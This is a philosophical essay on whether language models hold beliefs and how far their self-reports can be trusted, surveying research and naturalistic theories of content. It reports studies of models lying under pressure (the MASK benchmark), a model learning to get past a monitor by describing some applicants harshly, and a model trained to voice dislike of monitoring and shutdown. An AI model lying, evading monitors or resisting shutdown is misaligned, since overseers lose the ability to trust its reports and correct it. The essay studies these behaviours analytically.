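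People say what they believe for many reasons besides informing others. A job candidate says she believes in a charity's work because she wants the panel to trust her. A party member repeats the party's account of a lost election, partly to show loyalty. A man giving up smoking tells everyone at work that he is sure he can do it, so that he will be ashamed to fail. All three are practicing *strategic self-presentation*, which means choosing what to say or show of one's own mental states for its effect on an audience. They needn't be lying, since the candidate may believe every word she chose to win the panel's trust.

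Listeners know this and rely on avowals anyway. A speaker usually has more evidence about her own beliefs than anyone else has. She also takes a risk by stating them, because people who catch her acting otherwise will trust her less. An avowal can also help bring about what it describes. Announcing his plan gives the smoker a new reason to stick to it, so his colleagues can predict his conduct from the announcement even if he was wavering when he made it.

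Only some of this applies to language models. An instance has no reputation to protect (though the company behind it does), since the next user starts a new conversation. Commitment applies better, because an avowal early in a conversation becomes part of the text that the network continues and can make later replies consistent with it.

Training also shapes how a model describes itself, sometimes with little data. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a test of this on ten models. The experimenters trained each model only on brief reactions that would stem from one core belief about oneself, such as being worthless or unlovable. On a questionnaire, the models then chose that belief more often, by 14 to 24 percentage points, at levels the training had not covered. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin describe a related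 experiment by Chua and colleagues, who trained a model on 600 short question-and-answer pairs in which it claimed to be conscious. The model then expressed a desire for autonomy and a dislike of monitoring and shutdown. If a few hundred examples can change so much of what a system says about itself, its statements may be better evidence of its recent training than of anything it has discovered by introspection.

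### Four explanations of "I believe"

Suppose an assistant writes, "I believe the museum is closed on Mondays." This is a sincere report only if some belief-like state about the museum produced the sentence. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, adds that people converse for reasons. For instance, they ask a question because they want to know something and think the hearer may know it. A fully sincere report would therefore also require the assistant to have a reason for telling the user.

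The sentence could instead be imitation. People who are slightly unsure of opening hours often write "I believe", and the network has learned the phrase from them. "I believe the museum is closed" is often only a cautious way of saying that the museum is closed.

When a system is playing a role, the belief it states belongs to the character. If the user has asked for a tour guide from 1955, the guide may "believe" that the museum keeps hours it dropped decades ago. The system may also have chosen a statement for its effect, perhaps because it expects the user to stop asking about Monday hours.

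A researcher can try to separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. She could show the assistant a notice that the museum now opens on Mondays, which should change a sincere report. She could end the role play, or tell the assistant that the user will be delighted to hear that the museum is closed. If only the phrasing of her question makes a difference, imitation becomes more likely. However, more than one explanation may be correct. Children, for example, learn to say "I believe" by copying adults and later use the words sincerely.

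### The circularity problem

People often dismiss what a chatbot says about itself by saying that it only tells users what they want to hear. Taken literally, this implies that the chatbot has an aim and beliefs about its users. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. It is hard to see how anything could attempt that without something like a goal and an expectation of how the other entity will respond.

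A critic can't use strategic self-presentation as evidence that a system has no beliefs. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it admires her poem, and it does so because it expects praise to keep her subscribed. That is a reason to doubt that it admires the poem, but it is also a reason to ascribe to it a belief about what will keep her subscribed.

The critic can respond in two ways. She can withdraw the word "strategic" and say that developers rewarded replies that people liked, so the program now produces such replies without aiming at anything. Or she can keep the word and attribute the strategy to someone other than the program, just as the strategy behind a recorded message telling callers that their call is important is the company's. Both positions are coherent, and neither ascribes beliefs to the machine. But both are claims about how the output is produced, so she needs evidence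 for them.

Similarly, defenders of machine belief can't show that a chatbot has aims merely by calling its output manipulative, because that description may be wrong.

### Flattery without a listener in mind

Flattery is a good test of the circularity argument because a program that opened every reply with "What a wonderful question!" would flatter people without having any representation of them. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by Murray Shanahan, argues that a simple question-answering system built on a language model doesn't understand what the person wants to know or how the answer will affect her beliefs. If that is true of a chatbot, its praise can't literally be strategic.

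Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, which it can't change. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but does so by instinct. A dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden may whine when it doesn't need to go out, without any idea of what its owner believes. At the top of the scale, a poker player bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will conclude, and would act differently if she thought he would see through it.

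One can tell the dog from the poker player by varying what the audience believes. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that suggests a learned habit.

The same method would work for flattery. Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot the same mediocre essay with notes from three users. The first says she wrote it. The second says a rival wrote it and she hopes to see it rejected. The third says she wrote it but works only with editors who find plenty of faults. A program with a fixed habit of praise praises the essay every time. One that has learned to respond to "I wrote this" with praise does so for the first and third users, though the third wants criticism. A program that represents what each user wants should praise the essay for the first user and criticise it for the other two. Success on three notes wouldn't prove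 much, since training might have supplied a habit for each, but success with many unfamiliar users would be harder to explain by habit.

If the chatbot fails, its praise is poor evidence that it thinks well of the essay, and we can say so without ascribing any beliefs to it. The circularity argument therefore supports only ascriptions that rest on real strategy. Much of what people call manipulation by chatbots may be closer to the dog's whining.

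Smith and colleagues discuss a case that is harder to classify. A model summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides whether to lend. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been planning to get past the monitor, or it may only have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some groups. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

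### What models say under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model states when it has an incentive to say something false with what it states when it has no such incentive. The comparison is meant to separate honesty from accuracy, because a model that sincerely repeats a common mistake is inaccurate but not dishonest.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the United States poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent. A human-written *pressure prompt* puts the model in a situation that favours a false statement. It might ask the model to draft a speech for an official who wants to claim that the rate was under 5 per cent. Separately, Ren and colleagues ask the model about the rate three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they treat them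 as the model's belief $B$.

Another language model then identifies which version of the fact each answer supports, and a program compares the belief $B$ with the statement $S$ made under pressure. The example counts as a lie if $S \neq B$, but not if the model avoided the question or had no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic verdict agreed with theirs on 86.4 per cent of them.

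The researchers tested 30 models, and most of those they list lied in more than a third of the examples. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these percentages are weak evidence about the systems people use now. Among 27 of the models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

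The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so it counts evasive answers the same as honest ones, which may be too generous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4 per cent. But no model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46 per cent of the examples, so in at least 27 per cent Claude 3.7 Sonnet either avoided the question or had no consistent answer to contradict.

As a check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, in a follow-up meant to remove the pressure, whether it had lied in its earlier answers. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 per cent of the cases that the benchmark had classed as clearly honest or clearly dishonest. This is some evidence that self-reports become reliable again once the pressure is gone. The check is not fully independent, because it uses one kind of unpressured statement to confirm a method based on another.

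MASK gives good evidence that a model's statements under pressure can differ from a stable answer it gives elsewhere. Calling such a statement a lie requires more, because Ren and colleagues define lying as intending the receiver to believe the false statement. They built scenarios in which the output could plausibly mislead someone, but they didn't test whether the model intended it to. The flattery problem applies here too, since a model might write a false speech because it has learned to complete drafts as asked, without aiming to affect what anyone believes.

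### When the context changes the belief

Smith and colleagues raise two objections to using MASK's individual verdicts as labels for deception. The first is that a model may treat the scenario as fiction. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent at a secure facility after an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, and described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a short story would. If the model was writing fiction, it wasn't lying to the user, just as an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to her readers.

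In the category this example belongs to, the prompt itself supplies the fact. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that MASK includes no neutral questions in that category. The supposed belief is therefore just what the prompt said, and Smith and colleagues doubt whether the model accepted it.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. Most of the models rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of whoever wrote a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher for MASK prompts but seldom did for real ones. The question itself may have made the model suspicious, so this doesn't establish that it regarded the MASK scenes as fiction while responding to them.

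Smith and colleagues' other objection is that a prompt can change what a model believes. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim, even though telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked after a MASK prompt. Instructing it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same lasting effect. They conclude that simply telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about its identity.

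If so, a researcher who compared the two contexts would record a mistake as a lie. A traveller who says "gate 9", hears an announcement and then says "gate 12" hasn't lied either time. Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and left out prompts that claim new evidence for the false answer, but that doesn't exclude prompts that change a belief just by stating something in passing.

A model may also say something false because it is trying to obey an awkward instruction. Smith and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about viruses in which the user says that a correct answer will help him build a weapon and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. A competent deceiver would not have revealed this, so perhaps the model was trying to refuse within the required format, though it might also have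 been attempting to deceive him and doing it badly.

Comparisons between contexts can still be useful despite these objections, but a researcher has to check whether the system still holds the belief after the context changes, for example by asking the neutral question again inside the pressured conversation. Smith and colleagues note that this check is least reliable when it matters most, because a system that is keeping up a lie may give the researcher the same false answer.

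### Does the player believe what the character says?

If a model tells one user that it is Gemini and another that it is Qwen, we can avoid a contradiction by attributing the two beliefs to different things. This is only worth doing if the two cases differ in more than the words the model produces.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for such a difference. They had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin and collected false statements that each figure would probably have accepted. One of Darwin's was that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. They then applied truth probes to the models' activations and scored the statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

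After training on 300 in-character answers per figure, Llama 3.3 70B gave convincing performances, but the figures' false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on the scale. When made to assert one of these beliefs and then told that many experts disagreed, the model stood by the claim 14 per cent of the time. After more thorough training, on a written account of the character's outlook and on introspective self-descriptions, the false beliefs rose by 0.12, and the model defended them 62 per cent of the time.

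The largest change came from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model malicious across many subjects. Falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in the Llama model. The historical role play used different statements, so the sizes of the changes aren't strictly comparable.

Role play did have some effect inside the network. When a simple prompt told the model to be Darwin, false statements he would have accepted lost less of their truth score than false statements he would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may track something other than belief. Still, their results suggest that what a prompted character says it believes is weak evidence of what the network otherwise treats as true, and that training can narrow the gap between the two.

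Beckmann and Butlin cite contrary evidence from Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a direction separating true from false claims depended on the persona. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a few personas, such as the helpful assistant, reach deep into the system, while roles such as Darwin are shallow performances on top of them. That would reconcile the findings, but it requires a way to tell personas from roles other than just checking how deep the change went.

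### Role play and make-believe

Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we can describe a chatbot's character as lying or self-aware without attributing to the language model human characteristics it lacks. The mere roleplay view developed from this proposal. On their account, "I believe X" is a line in a performance, and it may fit the character perfectly without being evidence of any belief behind the character.

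In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) places the pretence with the user instead. He holds that a chatbot's output has no literal meaning, because the main theories of meaning require a speaker to have communicative intentions, the right causal connections to things, or the ability to follow conventions. He argues that people treat the output as meaningful by playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop. The text on the screen can prompt us to imagine a speaker even if nothing intended to speak, just as an actor can use a banana as Brutus's dagger whatever the farmer intended when growing it.

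Mallory defends the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. The secretary had watched him write the program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum considered such reactions delusional. Mallory replies that the secretary could rationally have imagined an intelligent listener while believing there was none, just as people cry at plays without believing the events are real.

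Make-believe can also convey facts. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine a boot, and so tells us where the town is. In the same way, a user can learn from a chatbot that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso. Mallory compares this with learning from scientific instruments. On this comparison, an avowal such as "I believe the museum is closed" can be useful evidence about the museum, and perhaps about the program's later output, without being anyone's testimony.

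Mallory's premise is contested. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a version of it in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models can't plausibly have. If Lederman and Mahowald are right about inherited meaning, the premise is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument also can't settle whether a chatbot has intentional states, because it assumes that chatbots lack some of them. Mallory applied his theory only to the chatbots that existed when he wrote.

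### Candidates for the believer

If there is a believer, Chalmers favours the conversation's thread, though there are several other candidates. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum essay on his view, compares a virtual entity of this kind to an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart for the customer whichever computers run it. If Chalmers is right, the entity that said "I believe X" on Monday can still answer for it on Tuesday if the user reopens the conversation, even if the company has switched models overnight.

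Beckmann and Butlin count a new mind when a conversation switches to a different model, because of how the models compute. As a model reads and writes, it stores numbers for each token and uses them in later computations. A different model can't use those numbers, so it has to process the transcript again and form its own. Suppose the user asks after the switch, "Why did you believe that?" The new model can read the old sentence but doesn't have the states that produced it, so its explanation is an interpretation of another model's remark. For this kind of question, their view seems preferable to Chalmers's. If the user only wants to hold her interlocutor to an earlier promise, it may be more useful to treat the thread as the interlocutor, as Chalmers does.

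Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further, arguing that too little connects one step of computation with the next for any lasting interlocutor to exist. They answer that he overlooks the numbers stored from earlier steps. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, predicting the token after a 100-token text draws on about 64,000 separate links to earlier positions.

Goldstein and Lederman look for the entity whose behaviour we can predict best by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In Beckmann and Butlin's account, they choose the instance, and expect it to be helpful, honest and harmless except where the prompt gives it further goals. A whole model is a poor candidate because its behaviour varies so much between conversations. Smolin and Wilder's finding that beliefs shift with the reasoning text also supports choosing the instance. But Beckmann and Butlin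 object that an instance can change character without being told to. Over long conversations, some users have drawn chatbots into a persona, which Chalmers calls "Aura", that claims to be conscious. Aura describes itself quite differently from the assistant, and knowing which persona is active would improve our predictions.

This leads Beckmann and Butlin to two further candidates. On the *instance-persona* view, a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds in succession. But Aura can draw on everything the network stored while it was being the assistant, so she would begin already connected to another mind's past. On the *model-persona* view, Aura is a single mind wherever the same model produces her. If a company deleted a user's account, the user could find her again in a new conversation. But if two users credibly told Aura incompatible things about recent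 events, the same mind would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with a person who believes different things at different times, and leave all these options open.

A researcher may not need to pick one bearer for every belief to decide what an avowal is evidence of. She can check whether the avowal persists when the role or the conversation changes. If it disappears when the role ends, like the muddled secretary's mistake about the meeting, she should ascribe the belief to the character at most. If it lasts through changes of role but depends on a document in the conversation, the belief belongs to the instance. If it recurs in fresh conversations with different prompts, there is a case for ascribing the belief to the model. This approach fits Shanahan's suggestion in later work that the referent of a language model's "I" may vary with context.

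### How much weight to give a self-report

When an assistant says "I believe the museum is closed on Mondays", the user usually wants to know about the museum, not the assistant. She can trust the statement about as much as the assistant has been right on similar matters. The assistant's statements about itself deserve less trust, because she has seldom had a chance to check them and training can easily change them. If it says it loved her poem, for example, she shouldn't think more highly of the poem as a result.

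Researchers who want to predict a system can treat its self-reports as measurements whose accuracy depends on the conditions. For the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, one stated probability contained most of the information needed to predict related decisions, but those models had no incentive to misreport. MASK shows that statements can be much less reliable when there is such an incentive, at least in older models. Researchers should therefore weigh a self-report by how well similar reports have matched conduct in similar conditions, and give it little weight where nobody has made that comparison.

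For a philosopher who wants to know what belief is, the words "I believe" are almost no evidence by themselves that a system has beliefs, because a network trained on human writing would produce them either way. Stronger evidence would be that a report depends on the internal state it describes, which researchers can test by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes too.

In a small experiment of this kind, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into the Aura persona. They left the transcript unchanged but altered some of the stored numbers for the model's own earlier replies, pushing them towards the assistant persona. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered version called itself a language model every time. The self-description therefore depended on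 an internal state, the persona, even though the system was a language model in both conditions.

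## Naturalistic theories of belief and what they imply for machines

Showing that a self-description depends on an internal state doesn't explain what makes that state about anything. A philosopher who wants to naturalise belief has to explain this without using "means", "refers" or "thinks", since those words assume what she is trying to explain. She may appeal to causes, probabilities, structure and history.

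A naturalistic theory of belief has to explain why a state has the content it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the thought that blossoms are forming. A theory of content should explain why that thought is about blossoms forming and not about pigs flying, or about nothing. A theory of belief also has to explain why a state with that content is a belief and not a wish or a guess.

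A theory of content must also allow for mistakes. Suppose that dogs usually cause a certain state in a girl's brain, but at dusk a fox sometimes causes it. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about dogs-or-foxes, and she is never wrong. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. *Teleological Functionalism* (1997) explains that theories based on causes or information need a principled way to rule out cases in which a state occurs in the wrong circumstances.

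In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) survey the leading naturalistic theories of content and argue that language models meet the main condition of each. They conclude that the models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

### Information

Smoke carries information about fire. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state $s$ carries the information that $p$ if and only if

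$$P(p \mid s) = 1,$$

provided that certain background conditions hold. This leaves no room for error, because a state that guarantees a fire never occurs without one. Dretske therefore ties what a state represents to the information it carried at the end of the period in which the subject learned to use it. If the girl learned in daylight, with only dogs around, her state represents dogs, and the fox at dusk makes it false.

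Other theorists require only that the state make $p$ more probable, so that $P(p \mid s) > P(p)$. This makes error easy to explain, but it is harder to explain the state's content, meaning what it represents, because a state raises the probability of many things at once. Dark clouds, for example, make rain, wet pavements and cancelled cricket matches all more likely.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Using its activations, probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The right board is clearly more probable given the activations. It is harder to say whether the activations meet Dretske's stricter condition, because the remaining errors could come from the probes or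 from the network.

Carrying information may not be enough for representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein add the philosopher Jerry Fodor's requirement that a representation must help to produce behaviour. Li and colleagues edited the activations for particular squares, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board, even when those moves were illegal on the real one.

Goldstein and Levinstein are right that an informational theory of belief poses no special barrier for machines. But in a game, the list of moves completely determines the board, so any state that carries information about the board also carries information about the list. Similarly, an activation that makes it more likely that Paris is in France also makes it more likely that people write that it is. We can't tell from information alone whether such a state is about the city or about what people write.

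### Causes

Causal theories hold that a state represents what causes it in the right way. Dennis Stampe proposed that a state represents $p$ if it is causally correlated with $p$ under optimal conditions. On this view, a fox seen at dusk can cause a mistaken belief because dusk is not an optimal condition for seeing.

Fodor's proposal explains mistaken thoughts without mentioning optimal conditions. Zebras cause a woman to have zebra thoughts, and a cleverly painted mule might too, but only because zebras do. If zebras stopped causing the thought, painted mules would stop too, but she could stop being fooled by mules and still recognise zebras. Fodor concludes that the thought is about zebras and that she is mistaken when a mule causes it.

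Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a network trained only on text is still causally connected to cats, because cats cause people to write about them and this text causes the network's activations. They add that causal theories must already accept indirect connections. A barometer's reading, for example, represents the coming storm although neither causes the other; low air pressure causes both.

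A causal chain links cats to a text-only network, but the network may still fail Fodor's test for having a state about cats. If everybody began using "cat" for dogs tomorrow, the network would respond to the word as before, because its weights are fixed, but it would no longer have any connection to cats. If it stopped responding to the word, it would lose its connection to cats as well. The connection to cats thus seems to depend on the connection to the word, and not the other way round, which suggests that the state is about the word. A person who forgot the word, by contrast, would still recognise a cat. One could reply that the network formed this state because people wrote about cats, but that appeals to the network's history, which Fodor's test leaves out.

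The difficulty is smaller for models that also process images, such as GPT-4o and Gemini. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that these models represent pictures and words in a shared space, so a photograph of a cat can produce the relevant activations without the word "cat".

### Structure

According to structural theories, mental states represent the world only if the relations among them mirror relations among the things they represent. Similarly, a map represents a region because distances between marks on the paper mirror distances between places, and the map is wrong when the two sets of relations don't match.

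Language models do well on this condition. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained probes that could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 models. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, which had been trained only on text, examples that matched the names of reddish colours with their numerical codes. The model could then often match the names of blues with their codes, apparently because it had learned how red and blue are related.

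Goldstein and Levinstein concede that structure alone may not settle what a state represents. Suppose three internal states lie in a line, with gaps of 2 and 3 units. They mirror three towns along a road with gaps of 2 and 3 miles, but they also mirror three battles with gaps of 2 and 3 years. If the second gap between the towns were 4 miles instead, the states would no longer match the towns but would still match the battles. We would need something besides structure to determine what the states are about before we could say whether they were in error.

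Patel and Pavlick described a grid to GPT-3, with a single 1 among zeros, and asked in which direction the 1 lay. After a few examples, GPT-3 could answer even when they had rotated the grid so that the direction words no longer had their usual meanings. Goldstein and Levinstein rightly take this as evidence of a stable internal map of directions. But the map fits the rotated world as easily as the real one, so fitting the real one doesn't by itself make any part of the map about north.

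### Function and selection

*Teleosemantic* theories explain a state's content by its function, and usually explain that function by what evolution selected the state to do. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping it, and it keeps that function even when it fails to pump. Likewise, a state can have the function of tracking something and still occur when that thing is absent. This gives teleosemantics the most natural account of error among the four theories.

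Karen Neander gives the example of toads, which evolved a state that occurs in response to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with this state caught more flies. Neander concludes that the state represents small, dark, moving objects. So if a toad snaps at a dark pellet rolling past, its state is accurate on her account, though it would be mistaken if its function were to find flies. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to the approach, because a state without a definite function has no definite content.

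Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of selection. It keeps the weights that reduce a network's prediction errors, much as evolution keeps traits that help animals reproduce. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in the direction of fewer errors. That seems right, since a trait gets its function from the reason it lasted, however it arose.

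A version of the toad problem remains, because training may not settle what a network's internal state represents. Early training rewards a network for predicting text. Tracking the board is a good way to predict Othello moves, and, as Goldstein and Levinstein say, some grasp of physics would help a network predict a physics textbook. But suppose thousands of web pages repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Training then favours a state that leads the network to predict the myth. That state could be a false representation of the Wall or an accurate representation of what people write about it. Later training on human ratings rewards true answers more often but leaves a similar doubt. Friedl and colleagues' weather reporter, for example, may learn to report whatever its developers will judge correct.

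Training also didn't select a state for representing next Tuesday's meeting, because nobody had arranged the meeting yet. If an assistant represents that meeting, the state that does so must get its function from the general mechanism that produces such states. A person's new thought would have to get its function in the same way, so this objection doesn't apply only to machines.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman case, quoted in *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014), tests theories on which having beliefs requires a history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has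 never met them, and that he has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes.

Teleosemantics also implies that Swampman has no beliefs, because evolution and learning never selected any of his states. Many philosophers can't accept this. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who favour naturalistic accounts, in which the Swampman case was the most important reason for not adopting teleosemantics. Dretske's theory has the same difficulty, because Swampman had no learning period. A purely structural theory avoids it, because his brain has the same structure as Davidson's. Dispositionalists can also count him as a believer from his first minute, if he is disposed to act, feel and reason as Davidson was.

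For a machine, the equivalent would be a faulty disk that fills up with random numbers that happen to match a trained network's weights exactly. A network with those weights would give the same answers and the same probe readings as the trained one. If content requires a history of selection, only the trained network could have it. Researchers could therefore never establish that a network has content without knowing where the network came from.

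It is odd to say that Swampman, an accidental physical duplicate of Davidson, has no beliefs, but some things do depend on their history. If spilled ink happened to turn a scrap of paper into a perfect copy of a banknote, it wouldn't be money. The two sides disagree about whether belief depends on history in the same way, so Swampman doesn't refute historical theories for anyone willing to accept that he has no beliefs. The example is also no reason to deny content to real language models, because they have a history of training. Davidson's own argument is more of a threat to text-only models, because it denies Swampman thoughts about Davidson's friends on the grounds that he has never met them, and text-only models haven't met anyone either.

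### From content to belief

Suppose that one of these theories is correct and a network has a state with the content that it will rain tomorrow. That content alone doesn't make the state a belief, since someone can also hope or imagine that it will rain. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* notes that many philosophers and cognitive scientists distinguish belief from these other attitudes by its *functional role*, which is what tends to produce it and what it does in the system. For example, someone who believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella.

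Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. On this view, Othello-GPT could represent the whole board without believing anything about it, because the information serves no evident aim beyond continuing a list of moves.

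Stable dispositions would help to show whether a state functions as a belief or as a temporary assumption. If a calendar assistant believes a meeting is on Tuesday, it should keep acting on that date when the user words her request differently. If it stops after one reply, it may only have been assuming the date for that reply.

Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of such dispositions in games. Mei and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's chatbots play the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a way to split some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 tended to make higher offers as the proposer after it had played the responder. Newer coding agents provide better evidence, because they break a task into steps, write a plan, run tests and change their approach when something fails, often across many files.

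Goldstein and Levinstein still regard the question as open. An agent gets its goals from the user's instructions and usually begins each session with no memory of earlier ones. Its behaviour also depends on early training, later training and prompts, with no clear order of priority among them. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, because a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently.

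Some of these points are weaker than others. An employee who books a room because her manager told her to still intends to book it, so an aim needn't be one's own invention. An agent that kept notes between sessions would partly solve the problem of memory. Instability is harder to dismiss, and Smolin and Wilder's results for the strongest models don't help much because their prompts supplied the stakes.

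Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies to the instability objection. Perhaps every conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps there is a single agent with one stable goal behind all its outputs, such as pleasing the user, and it doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply needs independent evidence that the model aims to please the user, because almost any output could please somebody. Researchers could test for this goal by changing what would please the user while leaving everything else the same. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves propose varying the prompts in game experiments to see whether a model keeps the same strategy.

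### Deep and superficial theories

The extent to which further evidence could settle whether a machine has beliefs depends on what a belief is. On *deep* theories, a believer must have a particular inner organisation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) argue in *Against Dispositionalism* that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a structured mental representation. A structured representation has parts that can recombine, so a mind that can represent a dog biting a man can use the same parts to represent a man biting a dog. Psychologists would discover what the relation is by studying how beliefs are acquired, stored and changed.

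On this theory, some findings about how language models store and use information would count against attributing beliefs to them. Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that required "B is A". A model that had learned "Priya Shah is the mayor of Northby" might be unable to say who the mayor of Northby is, which is surprising if it has stored a structured representation of the fact. Other researchers suggest that Othello-GPT uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few general ones, to choose its moves from the board position. Goldstein and Levinstein say that this may make its behaviour less psychological.

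Schwitzgebel defends the opposite view in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. Superficialism is the view that whether something believes a proposition depends entirely on facts about it that are comparatively easy to observe. In his dispositionalist version, these facts are its dispositions to behave, to have conscious experiences and to draw inferences.

Schwitzgebel imagines an alien that finds an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet. It recoils in horror, wouldn't buy a pair except perhaps as a joke, and thinks less of anybody who chooses to wear them. It feels and reasons like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous, but its internal architecture is as different from ours as possible. Schwitzgebel expects most of us to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He then imagines a creature built almost exactly like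 us that never avoids, dislikes or criticises plaid dungarees. This creature doesn't seem to believe they are hideous, whatever is inside it.

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, feel and think in the ways typical of extraverts. Something in an extravert's brain produces this pattern, but a person whose brain produced the same pattern in a different way would be just as extraverted.

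Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that representations explain psychological findings that dispositions don't. Their view is attractive because a stored representation used by many mental processes would explain why the dispositions that make up a belief go together. By comparison, if being extraverted just is having a pattern of dispositions, calling a man extraverted doesn't explain why his talkativeness and his love of parties go together. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to such research, but says it yields a science of humans or mammals, not an account of belief that could also cover aliens and machines. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* he accuses representationalists of treating a cartoon sketch of the mind as fact.

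The alien example is a good argument against requiring human architecture for belief, but a weaker one for attributing beliefs to language models, because Schwitzgebel stipulates that the alien has the right experiences. He thinks something with no conscious experience could be at best a borderline believer, though he has a separate term, *belief\**, for having the non-conscious part of the pattern. A superficialist theory that counted only behaviour would be less restrictive. Schwitzgebel points out that, on such a theory, even a block of balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow always acted as a believer does.

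### True ascriptions without a natural kind

Posłajko rejects deep theories because he doubts that anything matches the stored inner causes that ordinary speakers expect. But in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), he denies that this makes belief ascriptions false. If a woman says that the sea is cold and acts accordingly, she meets our criteria for believing it, so it is true that she believes it, and therefore there are beliefs.

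Whether belief is a *natural kind* depends mainly on whether we can make surprising generalisations about believers. Posłajko compares valves with predators. We define both by what they do, but there are many sorts of valve and little to say about all of them beyond the definition. Predators apparently have a good deal in common besides hunting other animals. He thinks beliefs are more like valves. His *minimal non-realism* is the view that ascriptions of belief can be true and useful even though belief is not a natural kind. He holds this view tentatively and says new evidence could change his mind.

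In *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, part of a symposium on the book in the journal *Studia Semiotyczne*, Zawidzki objects that belief does support surprising predictions. Detectives, for example, work out what a suspect believes to trick him into incriminating himself. Zawidzki compares belief with money, which has no simple definition in physics but is plainly useful in economic predictions. He argues that if beliefs predicted nothing, it would be hard to explain why people rely on the concept so much.

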